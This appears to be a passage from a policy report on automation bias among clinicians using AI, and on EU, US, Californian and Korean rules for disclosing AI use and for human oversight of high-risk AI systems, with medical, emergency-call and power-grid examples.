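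#### Withholding doubtful outputs

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested whether software should hide outputs that are likely to be wrong. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each treated three patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the model made at least one potentially harmful prediction. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones.

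| Results where the model was likely to mislead | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. However, they had ticked a box confirming that the message did not mean this, and the form asked for a judgement on every condition. The extra missed treatments were concentrated among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but the study was too small to test that difference reliably.

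A real product would probably do worse than the system in the study, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A hospital's software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. Clinicians might then trust any errors it missed even more, because those predictions would appear to have been screened.

#### Alert fatigue

Withholding weak outputs also addresses alert fatigue, in which people stop giving alerts proper attention because so many are false. When a disease is rare, even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and the software flags five of them along with 5 per cent of the healthy women. The radiologist sees about 55 alerts, of which 50 are false. If she dismissed them all without looking, she would usually be right but would miss five cancers.

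The form of the alert matters too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that some doctors found the software's alert sound especially disturbing. They objected less to the box it drew around a suspected growth, though false boxes could be exhausting. A silent box is a sensible choice because the doctor is already watching the screen. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce interruptions, but it would also leave more real growths unflagged, and doctors who rely on the software might miss them.

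### Routing cases in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. AI software can instead sort the scans by risk and reserve the second reader for those most likely to show cancer. The MASAI trial tested this with almost 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored scans from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists saw the software's findings as they read.

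AI support increased cancer detection by 29 per cent and reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) followed the screened women to find cancers that screening had missed. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms.

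Doctors diagnosed interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a reduction of 12 per cent. The confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the result is less certain than AusDoc's headline suggests. The trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it prevents interval cancers.

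MASAI is still much stronger evidence than the laboratory studies, because it measured what happened to real patients in a working programme. It does not separate the effect of routing from the effect of the AI's findings on the radiologists. Those findings could have biased some radiologists, but the benefits outweighed any harm from this.

Another arrangement protects the radiologists' judgement more directly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This three-way reading outperformed conventional reading. The AI could not influence the initial readings, so the radiologists were closer to independent safeguards, although they could still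 defer to it in the discussion. However, this arrangement does not reduce the number of initial readings.

### Whether a doctor with AI does better than AI alone

MASAI shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it. It had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists using AI did better than the AI would have by itself.

When researchers have compared doctors using AI with the AI alone, the doctors have sometimes been less accurate. In the 2024 trial with 50 physicians, the language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors who could consult it scored only two points higher. Similarly, the lung pathologists gave the right diagnosis about 83 per cent of the time alone and 91 per cent with AI, while the AI alone was right almost 98 per cent of the time. With AI, the pathologists must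 therefore have been wrong in at least 340 cases that the AI got right, compared with 12 in which it misled them.

These results are weak evidence for removing the human, because trials like these use prepared cases with known answers. A working hospital has new scanners, incomplete records and patients unlike those in the training data, and the software's accuracy may fall without anyone noticing. A doctor who has examined the patient also has information the software lacks. The results better support measuring both how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Training doctors only to distrust AI might prevent a few wrong acceptances while causing many more wrong rejections.

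Doctors may also defer less in practice than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the doctors had probably not copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison could miss rare cases in which doctors accepted harmful advice.

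### Whether doctors lose their skills

Bainbridge's worry that automation erodes its operators' skills also applies to doctors. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software draws a box around suspected growths on the live video.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the following months, the centres used the software on randomly chosen dates. On days without it, the detection rate was 22.4 per cent.

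In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the table's percentages can't be compared between the two studies.

| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
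| Norwegian doctors, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The doctors in the Polish study had an average of 27 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have lost that much skill in about three months. They may have grown used to the software's help and searched less carefully on days without it. The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the original rate, which a loss of unaided skill alone cannot easily explain. However, the fall in unaided detection persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

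If doctors search less carefully on days without AI, earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefits. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials alternating between care with and without AI would then compare AI with normal care that was weaker than usual. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but both figures are below the rate before AI was introduced.

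Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the periods before and after AI. They suggest that any decline may disappear once the software is gone. But their trial could have missed a modest decline. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. They had also been practising for well over a year by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

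A temporary lapse would still matter, because software sometimes fails or is unavailable, and the doctor then has to find the growths without preparation. Hospitals could check for a lapse by switching the software off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and tracking what their doctors find. To protect patients on those days, a second doctor could review the video afterwards.

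## When people must be told that AI is involved

A doctor who sees a box appear around a suspected growth knows that software is helping her, but her patient may not. Whether anyone has to tell the patient depends on the kind of disclosure the rules require. A rule may require telling people that they are talking to a machine, that AI took part in a decision about them, or that a product contains AI.

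| What the person learns | Who needs to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That she is talking to a machine | Anyone who speaks or writes to it | Ask for a human, check the answers or keep private details back |
| That AI took part in a decision about her | The patient, caller or applicant whom the decision affects | Ask for an explanation, correct mistakes or challenge the decision |
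| That a product contains AI | Buyers, and professionals who will rely on it | Ask how the manufacturer tested it, and compare it with other products |

One service may require disclosure at three points. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent that answers the telephone, questions callers and ranks them by urgency. The hospital needs to be told about the AI before it buys the agent. A caller needs to be told when the agent answers, and again when she learns that the ranking has given her a two-hour wait.

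### The duty to identify a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers, the bodies that develop or market AI systems, to design them so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with AI. A chatbot company therefore cannot leave this notice to the shops and hospitals that use its product. Systems already on the market had to comply on the same day as new ones.

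The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. The Commission (2026) consulted on a draft in May and approved their content on 20 July, 13 days before the duty took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the disclosure duty applies when a system counts as AI, is capable of a genuine two-way exchange, communicates without a human intermediary, and interacts with a person. A facial-recognition gate is not covered because it collects data without holding an exchange. Software that helps a call-centre worker with her replies is not covered either, because the customer is dealing with her. But having someone on hand who could step in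 does not exempt a provider.

The notice must come no later than the start of the first interaction. Providers may choose its form, as long as people will notice it, understand it and be able to tell it apart from everything else on the screen or in the call.

| Notice | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's first message states that it is an AI system | Usually |
| A voice announces "This is an AI-powered assistant" as the call begins | Usually |
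| A distinctive tone plays as the call begins | No |
| The system is called an "assistant" | No, because a human could have the same title |
| A banner reads "Services on this website use AI" | No, because it does not identify which ones |
| A label reads "this system uses LLMs" | No, because it describes the technology and not what the user is dealing with |
| The terms and conditions or the manual mention AI | No, because people seldom read them |

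One notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders where people are more vulnerable or more easily misled, as with health advice or AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems to have mistaken it for a human. Too many reminders could cause alert fatigue.

The provider must take account of children, older people and people with disabilities if they are likely to use the system. The Commission recommends combining formats, because a deaf user can't hear a spoken notice and a blind user can't see an on-screen label. Article 50 relies on existing EU accessibility rules for public-sector websites and for certain products and services, and adds no standard of its own.

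A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority.

#### When the AI is obvious

No notice is necessary if the AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission would allow this exception only where there is almost no doubt that the AI is obvious. A provider must consider everyone likely to encounter the system, including people it did not design the system for. If these include children or others who might not recognise an AI, the provider cannot rely on the exception.

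Diagnostic software that only trained health professionals use is exempt from disclosure, as is a coding assistant for professional developers, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal is not. Public awareness that chatbots exist does not make it obvious that a particular chatbot is an AI. This seems right, since the better a system imitates a human, the less that general awareness helps a person recognise it.

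### A voice assistant, an emergency line and a brake

A car's voice assistant holds a two-way conversation with whoever is in the car, so Article 50(1) normally applies. The Commission exempts AI in home appliances that only helps to operate them, so a manufacturer might compare the assistant to a voice-controlled oven. That comparison could work for a system that only sets the temperature, but it is much weaker for an assistant that chats in a natural voice, particularly with children in the back seat.

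The duty to disclose applies to each new person, and a car may be unable to identify who is speaking, so telling the buyer once during setup would not be enough. A short spoken notice at the start of each session would reach the driver without drawing her eyes from the road, and a label on the screen could remind passengers. If the assistant calls a restaurant to book a table, it must also tell the person who answers that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling.

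An AI agent that answers emergency calls also needs to tell callers that it is an AI. The Act exempts some systems used to investigate crime, but not those that the public uses to report it. Saying "You are speaking to an AI system" takes about two seconds, a small delay even for someone reporting a heart attack. A long explanation of the technology would be much harder to justify. A reminder would be most useful when the agent's role changes, for example when it moves from taking the address to giving first-aid instructions.

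In another arrangement, a human answers the call while software listens and ranks its urgency. Article 50(1) does not apply because the caller is not talking to the machine, although the ranking may determine how soon an ambulance arrives. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* notes that call centres are rapidly adopting AI and that the Act classes such ranking systems as high-risk.

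Automatic emergency braking involves no conversation in which the system could be identified as AI. In any case, the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in vehicles, and Article 50 is not among them. Drivers still need to know that the car may brake by itself and when it may fail to do so. A notice that the braking system "uses AI" would not tell them either of these things. That information belongs in the manual and the sales material.

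If the voice assistant could also change lanes on command, it might count as a high-risk safety component and so be excluded from Article 50, even though a misunderstanding would then be more dangerous.

### When AI takes part in a decision

Article 26(11) of the Act applies to AI that makes or assists decisions about people. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal requires the deployer, the body using the system, to inform people that they are subject to it. If software has ranked a caller's urgency, the caller would therefore be entitled to know. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for these systems. Under a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the deployer should also tell people the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and their right to an explanation.

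A woman whose radiologist uses AI to read her mammogram may not be covered by either duty. Article 50(1) does not apply because she does not interact with the software. Article 26(11) covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, whereas diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. National medical law or data protection law may still entitle her to the information. Under the AI Act alone, however, someone who chats with a hospital's appointment bot is entitled to more disclosure than someone whose cancer diagnosis depends partly on software.

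### Medical rules in the United States

American medical rules mostly address the people who choose and use the software. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that the labelling of an AI-enabled device state that it contains AI and explain what the AI does. The FDA also recommended that the labelling describe the device's inputs and outputs, its performance, the data behind it and its known limitations.

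The FDA also publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. A patient or hospital can use the list to check whether a product contains AI, but an unlisted product may still contain it. The FDA compiles the list largely by searching manufacturers' summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive.

Much medical AI reaches doctors through electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in outside tests. Hospitals might want this information because knowing that a tool uses AI does not tell them how well it works. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction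 to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in the rules for health-record software. The case for removal is fairly good if the reader is a busy doctor with 31 entries to get through before treating a patient. It is weaker for the hospital committee that decides whether to switch the tool on, because the committee has more time and can ask the developer about the gaps.

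#### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter and throughout an online chat, and it must be spoken at the start and end of a recorded message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

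The message needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. The reasoning is that the patient is then relying on a professional who has taken responsibility for the message. The European Commission takes a similar approach to chat services that mix human and AI replies, where a reply needs no notice if a human has properly reviewed and sent it.

The exemption for reviewed messages works only if the reviewers catch the AI's errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. This was a small simulation, but the result fits other evidence of automation bias in medicine. The exemption therefore removes the warning from some messages that still contain AI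 errors.

The exemption is still defensible. Without it, a doctor who used AI to tidy her grammar would have to attach the same disclaimer as a clinic that sent messages nobody had read, and patients could no longer tell the two kinds of message apart. A better rule might keep the exemption but require clinics to audit a sample of reviewed messages. If doctors were sending 95 per cent of drafts unchanged within ten seconds, the clinic could not credibly claim that they had reviewed them.

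### South Korea's notice

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI. High-impact AI covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, transport, nuclear power, hiring and lending.

The Korean duty depends on what the AI is used for, so it can apply to a system that never converses with anyone. But the notice goes to users, whom the Act distinguishes from "affected persons". If a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, the hospital or its doctor may be the user and the patient only an affected person, so the patient might not be notified. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing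 any fines. For a large company, this fine is a much weaker deterrent than the European penalty.

### What disclosure does to people

Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as experienced human workers. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers ended the conversation sooner and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same script. The company lost sales, but customers were worse off only if they needed the product.

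Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. People cooperated more with a bot than with a human partner, as long as they believed the bot was human. When they knew it was a bot, this advantage disappeared and did not return as they gained experience playing with it.

The effects are smaller for medical advice. Reis and colleagues (2024) showed identical advice to 2,280 people in two studies and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people through Duke University's health system, asking them to judge replies to patients' messages. Respondents slightly preferred the replies that AI had written, and learning that AI had written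 them lowered satisfaction by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Both papers used hypothetical cases, so no participant had to decide whether to take a drug.

People can also believe a notice without responding any differently. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy, labelled as the work of an AI or a human expert, or unlabelled. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments shifted readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

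A notice therefore seems to matter most when a machine asks for something, such as money or cooperation, and less when it supplies information. None of these experiments involved an emergency, in which a frightened caller might hang up on a machine or follow its instructions without registering the notice.

### Whether notice is worth its cost

Better decisions are only part of the case for notice. Someone who confides in a voice on the telephone has an interest in knowing whether a person is listening, even if the advice would be the same. She may also want to withhold details or ask for a human, and she cannot make those choices if she has been deceived. On this view, the lost sales in Luo's experiment are partly an argument for disclosure, because they show how many customers cared about something the company had an incentive to hide.

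One objection to telling people that AI is involved is that it lowers their trust in accurate systems, and this objection is more serious in medicine. Suppose callers who follow an AI's advice make the right choice 90 per cent of the time, and those who ignore it make the right choice 80 per cent of the time. If a notice reduces the share who follow the advice from 90 to 70 per cent, correct choices fall from 89 to 87 per cent, which means 2,000 more wrong choices in 100,000 calls. If callers who follow the advice make the right choice only 60 per cent of the time, the same notice raises correct choices from 62 to 66 per cent.

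Callers cannot tell from a bare notice which of these systems they have reached. The notice lowers their trust in both, though they would do better to trust one system more and the other less. Adding a performance figure might help, such as how often nurses agree with the agent's advice, but most callers could not judge it during a call. Because callers cannot test the system themselves, regulators and hospitals have to test it beforehand.

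Hiding the use of AI would be a poor way to protect trust, however. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, but less still if they learned of it from someone else. A hospital that hides an accurate system risks losing more trust if a patient finds out than it would have lost by disclosing it, and the patient may then doubt its human staff as well.

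Telling people that AI is involved can also shift responsibility onto them. A clinic might tell a patient that she is talking to an AI that can make mistakes, then argue that she should have checked its advice. Tesla made a similar argument about its warnings to drivers. But a driver can look at the road, whereas a patient often consults the system because she cannot judge the answer herself. The European Commission notes that complying with Article 50 does not make the use of a system lawful, and courts could apply the same principle to negligence. A warning justifies expecting more care from someone only if she has a practical way to be more careful.

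For most patients and callers, the practical way to act on an AI disclosure is to reach a human. California's AB 3030 requires instructions for doing so, while Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires only that people be informed they are dealing with a machine. Offering a human also requires enough staff. If an AI line takes 1,000 calls an hour, and one caller in ten asks for a person and needs six minutes, ten people would have to talk continuously to keep up. With fewer, the queue grows as long as calls keep arriving at that rate, and some callers will go back to the machine because no person has answered.

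## What the law requires of human oversight

Reaching a human helps a caller or patient only if the human can see what the machine did and change it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes this a design requirement for high-risk AI systems, which the Act considers a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their design, including "appropriate human-machine interface tools", must let people oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*).

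Human oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a stop control, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review. The provider must also plan for misuse it can reasonably foresee. If it expects tired staff to click through a warning, it should therefore not rely on that warning.

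### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The table's last column suggests what each ability would require of an interface.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | The system's current state, and a signal when its inputs or outputs look abnormal |
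| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Evidence she can check for herself, and practice at catching errors |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what each score or alert means |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to reject the output that is as easy as accepting it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control, and something safe to fall back on |

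Clause (b) is the weakest because it requires only awareness of automation bias. A doctor can know about the bias and still accept a wrong suggestion, as experienced radiologists did in experiments. A provider might try to comply with a training slide or an on-screen notice that AI can make mistakes, but neither would do much to help the doctor catch a mistake.

Clause (d) gives the overseer the power to reject an output but does not require rejecting it to be easy. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a busy person will accept more recommendations. Article 14 also sets no time limits, whereas the UN rules for driver assistance specify to the second when a warning must come. A single limit could hardly suit both exam-marking software and a power station, so standards for particular uses have to supply the detail.

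Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks let fewer wrong matches through. If each person would accept a wrong match 40 per cent of the time, both would accept it 16 per cent of the time if they judged independently, but 40 per cent of the time if the second simply followed the first. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, although a wrong match in those fields could lead to an arrest.

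### What the provider explains and the deployer arranges

An overseer cannot understand a system's limits if nobody has told her employer what they are. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions for use to give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable risks, the oversight measures under Article 14 and how to interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

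A rule like this would have made it harder for Boeing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But the instructions are for the deployer, so a power company could file them in its legal department and never show them to its control room operators.

Article 26 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the deployer its own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

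Authority and support are the most useful words in that list. A nurse who has to ask a manager before overruling a triage score is competent but lacks authority. If she has to review 40 scores in an hour, she has 90 seconds for each and may also lack enough support. The Act sets no maximum workload and leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff.

A 2026 amendment relaxed a related duty on AI literacy, which covers staff who work with any AI system. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so a deployer that gave them a short course without checking what they had learned would risk breaching it.

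### Which systems the duty covers

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how people use it. Annex I of the Act lists product laws, and Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, emergency triage and the operation of electricity supplies.

Article 14 applies directly to products under Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, but not to those under Section B, which include cars and aircraft. Almost none of the Act applies to Section B products, so any oversight requirements have to come through the laws for those sectors. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives lane assistance in vehicles as an example of AI that could count as a safety component because its failure could endanger people, but Article 14 would still not apply directly to a car's lane assistance.

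In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

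| Product or use | How oversight requirements reach it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply, emergency triage and other Annex III uses | Article 14 applies directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Article 14 applies directly, unless the Commission limits it where device law already gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
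| Cars and aircraft | The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain sector rules | No single date |

The duty to take requirements "into account" is weaker than the duty to reflect them, because the Commission could consider Article 14 and still adopt different rules for aircraft. That flexibility is reasonable where a sector already has more precise rules, as aviation does for autopilots. It leaves more doubt about newer systems, such as software that advises a pilot where to divert.

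For medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit, and those limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. Until it does, a manufacturer of diagnostic software cannot be sure how much of Article 14 will apply to its product.

Many older systems will be exempt from the rules for years. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. In 2030, a hospital could therefore buy a newly made device that was not designed to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

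#### Adding a human does not remove the duty

In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the Commission said that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person to approve every output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasoned that human involvement cannot change what a system is for or where people use it, and so has no effect on whether the system is high-risk. heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* likewise reports that a provider cannot exempt its product by adding a requirement for human intervention.

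This seems right, because if an approval button were enough to avoid Article 14, providers could escape the duty to make approval meaningful by adding a meaningless button. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, however, and the draft was open for comments until 23 July.

### An AI system in a power grid

Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity grid buys software to monitor it for signs of instability. When the software detects a dangerous pattern, it recommends disconnecting part of the network to protect the rest. If the operator wrongly accepts the recommendation, thousands of homes lose power unnecessarily, but a wrong refusal could black out the whole region.

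According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines treat such software as high-risk only if it is a safety component, is used in one of the listed sectors and belongs to an organisation the state has designated as a critical entity. The same software in the control room of an undesignated company would fall outside the rules, even if the staff using it were less experienced.

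The Commission also interprets "safety component" more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. Software that times a lift's doors can qualify even if its purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone, as Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) explains. A grid system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure. In its draft examples, the Commission excludes software that forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes, although it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

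Two of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but software that detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator" is not, because it only enriches the operator's decision. An operator makes the decision in both cases, and the Commission's general view is that the operator's involvement should not affect the classification. A provider could describe much the same product either way, so the final guidelines need a clearer distinction.

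The software in this example recommends disconnections, so it probably belongs in the high-risk group. Its provider would then have to work through the five clauses.

**Limits and anomalies.** If the provider trained the software mostly on data from mild winters, the instructions should state that it is less reliable in an ice storm, and the screen should show when conditions are unlike those in the training data. The screen should also show when a sensor has failed, or the operator could mistake missing data for a quiet grid.

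To reduce automation bias, the screen could show the measurements behind an alert alongside the recommendation, so that operators can check the recommendation against them. Operators also need practice with wrong recommendations, since they may go months without seeing one in ordinary work.

**Interpretation.** Suppose the software assesses the grid once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. Ten of those assessments coincide with real danger and the software catches nine. It also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 safe assessments, which makes about 53 a year. The share of alerts that are real is:

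9 / (9 + 53) ≈ 15%

An operator told that the software is "99.99 per cent accurate" might think that nearly every alert is real, when only about one in seven is. The interface should show her the one-in-seven figure. She should still take each alert seriously, because a one-in-seven chance of a regional blackout is high.

The operator must be able to disregard a recommendation herself. Reversing one she has already accepted is harder, because the company may need hours to reconnect a district safely. The design should therefore put most of the checking before the disconnection. An "undo" button would mislead her about how quickly the district can be reconnected.

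When operators switch off the software, the grid's conventional protection must keep running, and the operators must be able to manage without the software's advice. If they have not worked without that advice for two years, they may be reluctant to use the stop control even though it works.

All of this has to fit into the time available. If the operators have three minutes, and they need 20 seconds to notice an alert, 70 to check the measurements, 30 to decide and 40 to switch, they finish with 20 seconds to spare. If a supervisor also had to approve each disconnection, and this took another minute, the response would come too late. When a fault needs a response within a fraction of a second, nobody can approve it in time, so people can oversee the system only by setting its limits beforehand and reviewing what it did afterwards.

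### Turning the duty into a test

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define how effective it must be. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has officially referenced, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still in development in December 2025, according to Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

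#### Spain's guide

AESIA has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people catch them. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose. To pass, the doctor must notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one. AESIA limits this mode to test environments, because a planted error in real use could harm a patient.

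The guide does not set a pass mark, and small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a doctor catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. She also knows she is being tested and sees far more errors than in normal work, so her score is probably higher than her usual rate.

AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision. A log of final decisions alone would not show whether the doctor had changed anything.

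AESIA's advice on autonomy is less convincing. For high-risk systems it usually recommends a "human in the loop", who validates each action before it takes effect, over a "human on the loop", who can reverse actions afterwards. It applies this advice to the insulin pump. If a clinic had 200 patients who each needed four doses a day, a doctor would have to approve 800 doses a day, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. She would probably start approving them without much thought, and patients would go without insulin while they waited for her approval. A better design might let the pump act within limits the doctor has set and require her approval only for doses outside them.

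#### Levels of authority in aviation

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divided AI into three levels according to how much authority the human keeps. Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by analysing information or suggesting a decision, and the person keeps full authority. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. The person has full authority when the AI carries out tasks the person has assigned to it, but only partial authority when the two share a goal and can divide the work between them as they go. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which people have limited authority or none.

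EASA followed this in November 2025 with its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which covers trustworthiness, including human factors. Its approach has an advantage over a general duty of oversight because a manufacturer must define the pilot's role before showing that the interface supports it. An AI that only suggests diversion airports needs to show its reasons and the alternatives. An AI that shares control also needs to show which tasks it has taken on, or the crew could become as confused as the pilots of Asiana Flight 214.

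However, the level does not show whether a person can use her authority. A pilot has full authority over a Level 1 adviser even if its advice arrives too late for her to question it.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

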